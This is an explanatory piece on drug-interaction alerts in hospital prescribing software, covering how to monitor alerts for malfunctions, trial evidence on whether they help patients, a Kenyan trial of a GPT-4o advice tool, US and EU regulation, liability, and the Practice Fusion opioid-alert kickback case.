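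Even a team that monitors notification counts can be slow to find a fault. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Michigan of notifications about unsuitable anticoagulant prescriptions. After an upgrade in May 2024, the software could not assess new prescriptions for about seven months, and the median number of notifications fell from 28 a month to 9. Barnes and colleagues attribute the delay in fixing the error to natural variation in monthly counts, data that reached them up to four weeks late, and the time the hospital's technical staff then needed to find the cause. Before the upgrade, though, half the monthly counts had been between 26 and 32. An automatic warning for any month below 15, for example, would probably have started the search sooner.

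### A monitoring routine

No single check finds every problem, so a hospital needs several:

| Check | When | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Test orders | Every week, and after any change to the software, rules or drug codes | Rules that have stopped working or give the wrong alert |
| Alert counts for each rule | Every week or month | Sudden falls, sudden rises and slow drifts |
| Samples of accepted and overridden alerts | Every month | False alerts that doctors follow and correct ones they dismiss |
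| Harms without a warning | After each serious event | Missed interactions |

Staff enter test orders for fictional patients to confirm that each high-risk rule still works for every relevant product, code and route. The tests should include some orders that are not meant to trigger an alert. Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system, retesting old rules along with new ones, and having someone other than the person who built the rule test it.

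**Alert counts.** Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, plotted alert counts at the Mayo Clinic and looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. They then asked a panel of clinicians and technical staff to explain the changes. They left out interaction alerts, but the method could work for those too. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A change in an alert's count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a malfunction. One alert, about isolating infected patients, rose sharply with no technical fault just after the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

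A threshold of doubling or halving would miss some slow failures, such as that of the amiodarone reminder, whose shortfall averaged 29% over the whole period. For an interaction, the hospital could instead compare the number of alerts with the number of patients who received both drugs, which would also show whether alerts fell only because there were fewer prescriptions. For rare alerts, test orders are more useful than counts, because an alert that normally appears about once a month has a 5% chance of not appearing for three months even when the rule works.

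Reviewers should sample accepted alerts as well as overrides, and judge each order before they see what the doctor did. If Hospital B reviews 50 of each, it would expect to find about five justified alerts in each sample. Applied to all 200 accepted alerts and 800 overrides, that rate gives about 20 justified alerts that doctors accepted and 80 that they overrode, so doctors acted on only about 20 of 100 justified alerts. An estimate from a single sample is imprecise, because five in 50 could mean anywhere from about 27 to 174 justified alerts among the overrides, but it improves as the hospital combines several months of samples.

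Reviewers should also read the comments that doctors type when they override an alert. Staff at one hospital learned from a user's comment, "cyclosporine is eye drops!", that a rule did not distinguish eye drops from transplant medicine.

**Harms without a warning.** When a patient on warfarin bleeds seriously or needs a drug to reverse its effect, someone should check what else the patient was taking and whether the checker raised an alert. If it didn't, the cause could be a missing database entry, an outdated medication list, a severity setting that hid the alert or a broken rule. The hospital can then add the case to its test orders. Pharmacists' records of dangerous prescriptions they caught without an alert are useful in the same way, and they reveal missed interactions before a patient is harmed.

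## How to judge whether patients benefit

A checker can pass its tests, and prescribers can respond to it sensibly, without any patient being better off. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need to separate three results:

1. **Changed prescribing.** Doctors cancel or alter orders after an alert.
2. **Fewer dangerous combinations.** Fewer patients receive drugs that could harm them together.
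3. **Less harm.** Fewer patients bleed, collapse or die because of an interaction.

Suppose an alert leads a doctor to cancel trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin. The alert has changed the order, but it has spared the patient the combination only if no colleague orders the antibiotic again and a pharmacist wouldn't have stopped it anyway. Alerts prevent serious bleeding even less often, because most patients who take both drugs don't bleed seriously. If the replacement antibiotic fails to cure the infection, the patient is worse off even though the alert changed the order and prevented the combination.

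Most studies measure only the first or second result. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies of interaction alerts assessed clinical outcomes. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* lists five studies in primary and long-term care whose main outcome was harm, such as injuries from drugs or unplanned hospital admissions.

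### From a listed pair to a harmed patient

Three hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, introduced electronic prescribing without interaction alerts. Researchers reviewed 1,186 admissions there from before and after the change to see how many potential interactions harmed patients.

In one study, researchers counted every pair of drugs that the reference work Stockley's rated as a moderate or severe interaction. Pharmacists from outside the hospitals then judged whether each pair could harm the patient, considering 26 factors such as dose, age and kidney function. If the patient had received both drugs close enough together to interact, the pharmacists searched the record for signs of the expected harm. Two clinical pharmacologists separately judged how likely the interaction was to have caused the harm and how serious the harm was, and a panel settled their disagreements.

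| Stage | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Potential interaction | 15,860 |
| Clinically relevant interaction | 4,285 |
| Clinically relevant, and the patient received both drugs close together | 2,904 |
| Probable or certain harm | 76, in 11 patients |

The number of harmed patients depends on how sure the reviewers had to be. It rises from 11 to 27 if "possible" harm counts, and falls to 3 if only "certain" harm counts.

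These figures show that prescribing can change a lot with little benefit to patients. If alerts had led doctors to avoid a fifth of the potential interactions at random, the doctors would have avoided about 3,170 interactions, of which only about 15, or one in 209, were harmful. If one in 209 of the prescribing changes did comparable harm, for instance by leaving pain or an infection untreated, patients would be no better off overall. Alerts can do better than this only if doctors act mainly on those that warn of harmful interactions.

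### Two reviews that asked different questions

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total. All eight studies compared care with and without interaction checking.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
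| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Targeted interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Deaths | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The effect on prescribing is modest and uncertain. If 20% of doctors would make the safer choice without an alert, an odds ratio of 2.08 means that about 34% would make it with one. The ends of the interval correspond to 20% and 52%.

The data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of an interaction to a 34% increase. Holbrook and colleagues therefore found no reliable evidence of a benefit, but they did not show that alerts have no effect.

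The death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but they are based on very few deaths, about 45 in total if the groups were equal in size and every study recorded deaths. A few more or fewer deaths in either group would change the odds ratio considerably. The interval includes both a small reduction and a fourfold increase, so the result is not good evidence that alerts kill patients, but it gives no reason to assume they are harmless. One study found that patients with alerts left hospital three hours sooner, a difference that Holbrook and colleagues call possibly irrelevant.

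The estimates are imprecise, despite including 43,413 patients, for two reasons. First, five of the trials randomised groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or clinic. Patients in the same group tend to receive similar care, so each extra patient adds less information than an unrelated one would. Second, the studies' results disagreed, and the method used to combine them widens the interval when that happens.

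Another 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, sounds much more favourable, but it covers the effect of all kinds of prescribing alerts on what doctors order. Of its 69 studies, 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. These include eight of the nine studies of formulary alerts, which steer doctors towards the drugs their hospital or insurer prefers. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in only five of the ten studies that allowed them to be judged separately.

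The favourable review also counts studies without combining their results, so a small study carries as much weight as a large one. Most of its studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes. Fifty of the 56 non-randomised studies (89%) reported a benefit, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Weaker study designs may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit.

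Only 11 of the 69 studies reported on patients' health (the review's abstract says ten), and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In one of the other studies, surgical infections rose after alerts were introduced, though its authors considered the rate still acceptable. The two reviews are compatible, since alerts often change prescribing but interaction alerts do so less reliably than most. Few studies have measured the effect on patients' health.

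### Five Australian hospitals

Baysari, Li and colleagues used the three hospitals without alerts as the comparison group in a larger study, *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*. Two other hospitals introduced electronic records with interaction alerts. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from six months before and six months after the change.

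Of the 37,229 potential interactions found, 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient. Nearly half the patients (48%) had a clinically relevant interaction. Alerts made no significant difference to the rate of clinically relevant interactions or to harm.

The comparison group was essential because outcomes also improved at the hospitals without alerts. After those hospitals introduced electronic prescribing, the share of clinically relevant interactions that caused probable or certain harm fell from 2.5% to 0.9%. Chance or differences between patients may explain that fall, since a similar fall under a broader definition of harm was not statistically significant after adjustment. Patients also became less likely to receive both drugs in a clinically relevant pair. A hospital that introduced alerts together with electronic prescribing, and had no comparison group, could easily have credited the alerts with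 both improvements.

The negative result is stronger evidence about clinically relevant interactions than about harm. Clinically relevant interactions were common, so the study had a reasonable chance of detecting a large effect on them. Harm was much rarer. If 0.9% of patients are harmed, as at the three comparison hospitals, researchers need about 5,200 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. This study was far too small for that. Baysari and colleagues published the result as a conference abstract, which doesn't give the size of the changes or their confidence intervals.

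The hospitals were also not randomised. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari describes having "a lot of trouble" finding comparison hospitals willing to leave their interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked. She now advises against turning them on without smarter technology to select which ones appear. The evidence supports that advice for indiscriminate alerts, though it can't rule out that such alerts prevent some rare, serious harm.

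#### Alerts about opioids

A later analysis of the same hospitals helps explain the negative result. In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,144 adults who had received an opioid painkiller.

Alerts reduced the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction by 45% (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.74), but did not detectably affect clinically relevant interactions (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.55) and did not reduce harm. Only 11 patients were harmed, so the study provides little evidence on whether alerts increase or decrease harm.

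Doctors seem to have avoided mainly the less dangerous combinations, possibly because these were the easiest to give up. Most of the harmful interactions involved opioids with other drugs that slow brain activity, and a patient in severe pain who also needed a sedative may have had no good alternative. Counting only potential interactions would have made these alerts appear successful.

### Fewer, better-chosen alerts in intensive care

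A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested alerts limited to drug combinations that experts considered high-risk. The trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, describes how a national panel would choose these combinations in two rounds of assessment.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts without the new alerts and the units switch to them one after another in random order. Researchers can then compare each unit with its own earlier results and with units that haven't yet switched. The design suits hospitals that want the new system to cover all their patients eventually. Its weakness is that the new alerts are used mostly late in the trial, so researchers have to separate their effect from any general improvement over time.

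The analysis included 9,887 patients. For every 1,000 doses of medicine given, patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them, a difference of 26%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, which gives a fairer estimate, the difference was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

This is the best evidence that interaction alerts can achieve the second result. The researchers counted drugs that patients actually received, so an order that a doctor cancelled and then re-entered would not have counted as a success. However, five of the nine units already had interaction alerts and the other four didn't, so the 12% combines the effect of introducing alerts for the first time with the effect of replacing a broad set of alerts.

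There is less evidence on patients' health. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff monitored them better when a high-risk combination was unavoidable. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports the same two findings. Better monitoring could well prevent harm, for example if an ECG reveals a long QT interval before a dangerous rhythm develops. But length of stay is an indirect measure, because it also depends on how full the other wards are and is short for patients who die early. Neither finding shows how many patients avoided injury because of the alerts.

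### When a hospital enforces the alert

If doctors ignore too many good alerts, a hospital might make them comply. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, begun in August 2006, in which two Philadelphia hospitals tried this for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the risk of bleeding, which was the hospital's usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. The prescriber could get past the block only by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia.

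| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not ordered again within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The block clearly changed prescribing, making reordering about half as common. In the table, prescribers re-entered 42.8% of blocked orders within ten minutes, compared with 86.5% under usual practice. Strom and Schinnar describe prescribers as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

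The researchers also checked every month for patients whose necessary treatment was delayed or missed, and found four in the blocked group. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection was not prescribed it. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

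No infection or blood clot could be traced to the delays, and Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients was harmed. Strom and Schinnar leave open whether the benefits outweighed the risks, because nobody had reviewed patient records to see how many of those who received both drugs bled.

A rough calculation suggests that the block had a poor balance of benefit and harm. By the earlier estimate, taking both drugs adds about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points to the risk of major bleeding over two weeks. Even if the block had kept all 52 patients from taking both, it would have prevented at most about 0.3 major bleeds. Four delays would cancel out that benefit if each had about a one in 13 chance of causing comparable harm. Patients in these hospitals may have had a higher risk of bleeding than estimated, but the block also failed to prevent many of the combinations.

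The trial's measure of success is part of the problem. If a prescriber abandoned an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed and didn't reorder it within ten minutes, the trial counted this as the desired response. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* therefore lists the trial among the five in which interaction alerts improved prescribing, although the ethics board stopped the trial to protect patients.

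The alert's wording may have made matters worse. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Prescribers who ordered warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic, with no mention of a lower warfarin dose or an INR test. Although the warning was correct, following this advice could be a commission error.

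Hard stops also remove some of the protection patients get when doctors check alerts. A doctor who checks the record and finds that an ordinary alert is wrong can override it in seconds, but with a hard stop the doctor has to find a pharmacist while the patient waits. A hospital that blocks orders should therefore have someone check within hours that each affected patient is receiving suitable treatment.

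### Generative AI in Kenyan clinics

The gap between better decisions and better health also appears with language models. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2026 randomised trial at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool called AI Consult and left 51 without it.

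AI Consult used GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. It read each patient's record as the officer filled it in, then displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The officer could accept or ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Experts judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

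| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 patients | 17 patients |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI Consult and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 and 329. If some clinics had more failures regardless of who treated the patient, the raw totals would be misleading, and the adjustment corrects for this.

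The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could lie between 13 fewer and one more. Five fewer would be a worthwhile gain from a tool that cost about four US cents per patient. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a reduction of five per 1,000. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in admissions and deaths.

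In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high for officers with AI Consult as for those without it (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of this difference may reflect better notes rather than better care. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for feverish patients.

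Officers' responses to the advice may also have limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 284 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, disregarding good advice probably reduced the benefit more than accepting bad advice did.

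Earlier research on the tool was more promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics, and Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports the main result as 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors did not lead to a demonstrable fall in treatment failures, a contrast that Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. In their own test, AI advice raised doctors' adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%, but the test used 200 written scenarios, so there were no patients to follow up.

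The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about drug interactions. Only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, most had infections, and the researchers did not count dangerous drug combinations. AI Consult also advised on the whole consultation, so even a clear benefit could have come from better diagnoses. A trial in older patients who take many medicines could give a very different result, particularly with a newer model.

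### What one hospital can measure

Few hospitals could run a trial large enough to detect a reduction in harm, but many could test whether patients receive fewer clinically relevant drug combinations. About 43% of admissions at the three Australian comparison hospitals included at least one such combination. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in that share, a hospital would need to review about 315 patients with the alerts and 315 without. It would need perhaps half as many again, as the Kenyan researchers added, because patients treated by the same staff resemble one another.

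The hospital could switch on the alerts ward by ward in random order, as the Dutch units did, so that the wards still without them serve as a comparison. Pharmacists who don't know which wards have the alerts can review a random sample of patients, counting only drug combinations that the patients received. They should also follow up patients whose orders doctors cancelled after an alert, since a delayed antibiotic or a missed week of warfarin won't appear in a count of interactions. If several hospitals use the same definitions, they can pool their records of serious harm until there are enough cases to compare.

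## Who must check the tool and who answers for its errors

Most hospitals in the United States can install an interaction checker that the FDA has never reviewed. In the European Union, a checker that uses a patient's data is a medical device, and its manufacturer must show that it meets safety rules before selling it. Both systems rely on clinicians to catch the remaining errors.

### When a checker is a medical device in the United States

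In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, but only if the software passes four tests. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these statutory tests.

| The software must | What this means for an interaction checker |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images or signals | It can use a potassium result or a doctor's written report of an ECG, but can't measure the QT interval from the tracing |
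| Work from medical information | It can use the patient's record, drug labels and published studies |
| Support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing it | It can warn the doctor and list options |
| Let the clinician independently review the basis of its advice | It has to show its reasons and sources |

The FDA lists interaction, allergy and drug–disease alerts as examples of software that can be exempt. In its example, the interaction and allergy alerts rely on current labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources.

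Two software checks on the same drug can be regulated differently. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can be exempt from medical device regulation, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent.

The guidance doesn't mention hard stops, which are alerts that block an order, so it is difficult to tell whether the exemption covers them. A vendor shouldn't assume that it does, because a hard stop comes closer to directing the doctor's decision than an alert the doctor can dismiss. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. However, Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that such software still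 hasn't passed the third test, and that the FDA could change its policy.

### What counts as independent review

To pass the fourth test, a vendor must give doctors enough information to judge the advice for themselves. The FDA recommends that the vendor identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how the developers produced and tested its advice. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing data.

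The FDA recommends that interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the official drug labels on DailyMed. A warfarin alert that followed this advice would link to the evidence about the antibiotic and show the date and value of the latest INR, or show that there wasn't one.

The FDA attributes commission and omission errors to automation bias. It says the bias grows in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information, so it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can pass the fourth test.

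Earlier guidance discussed automation bias and urgency under the third test. The FDA moved that discussion to the fourth test on 6 January 2026, but the National Law Review noticed that a reference to urgent decisions remained under the third. The FDA issued a corrected version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

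The fourth test has a serious weakness because it depends on what the vendor intends to make possible, not on what doctors do. A checker could pass with a link that almost nobody opens, and in experiments, many people followed wrong alerts even with a drug reference at hand. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but testing whether doctors can find the source won't show whether they look for it on a busy shift or reject a false alert after reading it.

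The FDA's treatment of urgency has a similar gap. An alert about choosing an antibiotic for a stable patient can be exempt from regulation because the decision is not usually urgent. Yet the doctor may have only ten seconds to read the alert because other patients are waiting. The FDA regulates software used in emergencies because people don't have time to check it, and that reason would apply here too.

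### The European rules

In the leading European case, *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act directly on the body. Software that only displays the contraindications in the manufacturer's instructions is not a device. The case began when the trade association Snitem and Philips France challenged a French decree that required prescribing software to have a national certificate.

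The ruling applies to each function separately, so the interaction checker in a hospital record system can be a device even if the part that stores records is not. The manufacturer must put a CE mark on the device to declare that it meets EU requirements. Member states can't then require another certificate for the same function.

A checker that compares an order with the patient's data is therefore a medical device in Europe, while in the United States it can be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the comparison. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the current Medical Device Regulation also covers software with a medical purpose. Software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into at least class IIa under that regulation, the second-lowest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body must then assess whether the manufacturer complies.

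#### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

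These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to **2 August 2028** for AI in medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

Even after August 2028, some hospitals may buy AI checkers that don't have to meet the new requirements. If a vendor lawfully sold a model before that date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it makes a significant change to the design. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the vendor and user must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A hospital should ask when the product first went on sale and whether the vendor would treat retraining as a significant change.

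The human-oversight duty could also change before it takes effect. The 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties, including those in Article 14. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

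Vendors and hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, whatever its risk level, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular standard. A hospital could therefore meet this duty and still have doctors who follow false alerts.

### Three tools under both sets of rules

| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Curated list with references | Usually exempt | A device if it compares the order with the patient's data |
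| Opaque model trained on prescriptions | A device | A device, with high-risk AI duties from August 2028 |
| General language model that a doctor consults | Depends on the purpose for which the developer offers it | Not a device if the developer intends only general use |

A checker that uses a curated list of interactions fits the US exemption well, because a doctor can follow the reference behind a warfarin alert. In Europe, the AI Act probably doesn't cover a checker that only applies rules written by people. The boundary is less clear for more complex software, because the 2026 regulation includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" among its types of AI.

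The FDA gives an example that closely parallels an opaque drug alert model. Software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram, but doctors can't see which data it used, whether the developers tested it on independent cases, or what most influenced its advice. The FDA classes it as a device. Machine learning doesn't rule out an exemption, and a vendor might obtain one by disclosing more. But disclosure may not be enough for a model that flags an antibiotic because few doctors prescribe it. The FDA expects advice to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, and common practice may not qualify as one.

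None of the FDA's examples is a general language model, but if a developer offers one as an interaction checker, it has to pass the same four tests. The fourth would be hard to pass for a model that answers from its training and can't show where its advice came from. A model that retrieves passages from a drug reference has a better chance, as long as the passages support the answer.

In European law, whether software is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in 2025, takes that purpose partly from advertising. A developer that promotes its model for checking prescriptions therefore can't rely on instructions that call it general-purpose. A simple library search is not a device, but a search that processes ordinary language can be one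 if it serves a medical purpose. An assistant that a drug-reference publisher sells to doctors could well be a device on this basis.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, also states that the risk of harm doesn't determine whether software is a medical device. So a doctor can ask an unassessed chatbot about a far more dangerous combination than anything in the hospital's certified checker. Hospitals need their own rules, such as which models staff may consult and when a pharmacist must confirm the answer. A hospital that builds its own checker on a general model may also take on some of a developer's legal duties, because it has given the model a medical purpose.

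### Who should answer for which error

If a patient on warfarin bleeds after taking trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a regulator's approval of the checker doesn't settle who was at fault. The vendor may have left out a product code, or the hospital may have hidden alerts of that severity. The doctor may also have dismissed a correct warning. A sensible division gives each party responsibility for the errors it is best placed to find:

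| Party | Should answer for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Wrong entries, outdated evidence, undisclosed weaknesses | It knows how its staff built and tested the product |
| Hospital | Unsuitable settings, broken local codes, missing tests and monitoring | It controls the installation and sees results from many patients |
| Prescriber | The decision about this patient | The prescriber can question the patient and weigh the alternatives |
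| Pharmacist | Failing to raise a danger that the pharmacist knew about or should have noticed | The pharmacist can review the order before the patient takes the drug |

This is a practical division, not a statement of the law, which varies between countries and US states. Few court decisions have dealt with the checkers themselves. In 2012, Ridgely and Greenberg found almost none on vendors that leave an interaction off their lists.

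Courts have considered pharmacists' duties more directly. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a pharmacy had a duty to warn the patient or the prescriber because it knew about the patient's allergies and knew the prescribed drug was contraindicated. Under that reasoning, a pharmacist who knows of a danger can't simply rely on the doctor's decision to prescribe.

A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

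#### Should the clinician have the final responsibility?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision with the prescriber. The prescriber can find out things a vendor can't know, such as that a patient stopped warfarin last year or that the safer antibiotic failed last week, and can explain the choice to the patient. If vendors had to answer for every bad outcome, they would have even more reason to warn about everything. Patients also benefit when one person is responsible and can't blame the software for a clearly wrong decision.

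Holding prescribers responsible for the software's errors doesn't give them the time or information to check it. They can compare an alert with the patient's record, but they can't tell from an ordinary order screen that a software update has disabled a rule, and they can't review the evidence behind dozens of alerts during a shift. If the hospital blames the prescriber whenever the software is wrong, it also has less reason to look for the fault that will mislead the next one.

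Prescribers can be excused for missing errors they couldn't reasonably have found, but not for ignoring an obvious conflict with the patient's record. An investigation should establish what the screen displayed, what else the doctor could see and how much time the doctor had. A hospital that relies on doctors to check the tool should give them time to do so and measure whether they do.

### Practice Fusion: an alert that a drug company paid for

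Even a careful prescriber may not notice that someone has distorted the advice on purpose. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to doctors. According to Dorsey's *$145 Million Settlement* (2020), the company supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales.

The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how the vendor, Practice Fusion, sought nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert about pain. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Both companies expected it to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the manufacturer as a profitable investment. Dorsey notes that prosecutors said Practice Fusion's pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and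 Prevention.

MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports, citing court documents, that the system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. That figure doesn't show how many prescriptions the alerts changed or how many patients they harmed. The Department of Justice says only that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped to design.

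In 2020, Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid manufacturer and agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered 13 other sponsored-alert arrangements and claims that the company had dishonestly obtained certification for its software. The civil claims remained allegations, except for the conduct the company admitted in the criminal case.

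The alert was not about drug interactions, but a company could corrupt an interaction checker in the same way, for example by adding warnings about a competitor's drug or removing warnings about its own. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind some alerts, decide which patients would trigger them and write the text. A doctor who followed the link in such an alert might find that the cited guideline supported it, without learning that the sponsor had selected that guideline.

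The settlement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. A hospital can seek similar protection through a contract that requires the vendor to disclose who paid for, wrote and approved each rule. The hospital's pharmacists can then compare any sponsored rule with a guideline that the sponsor didn't choose.
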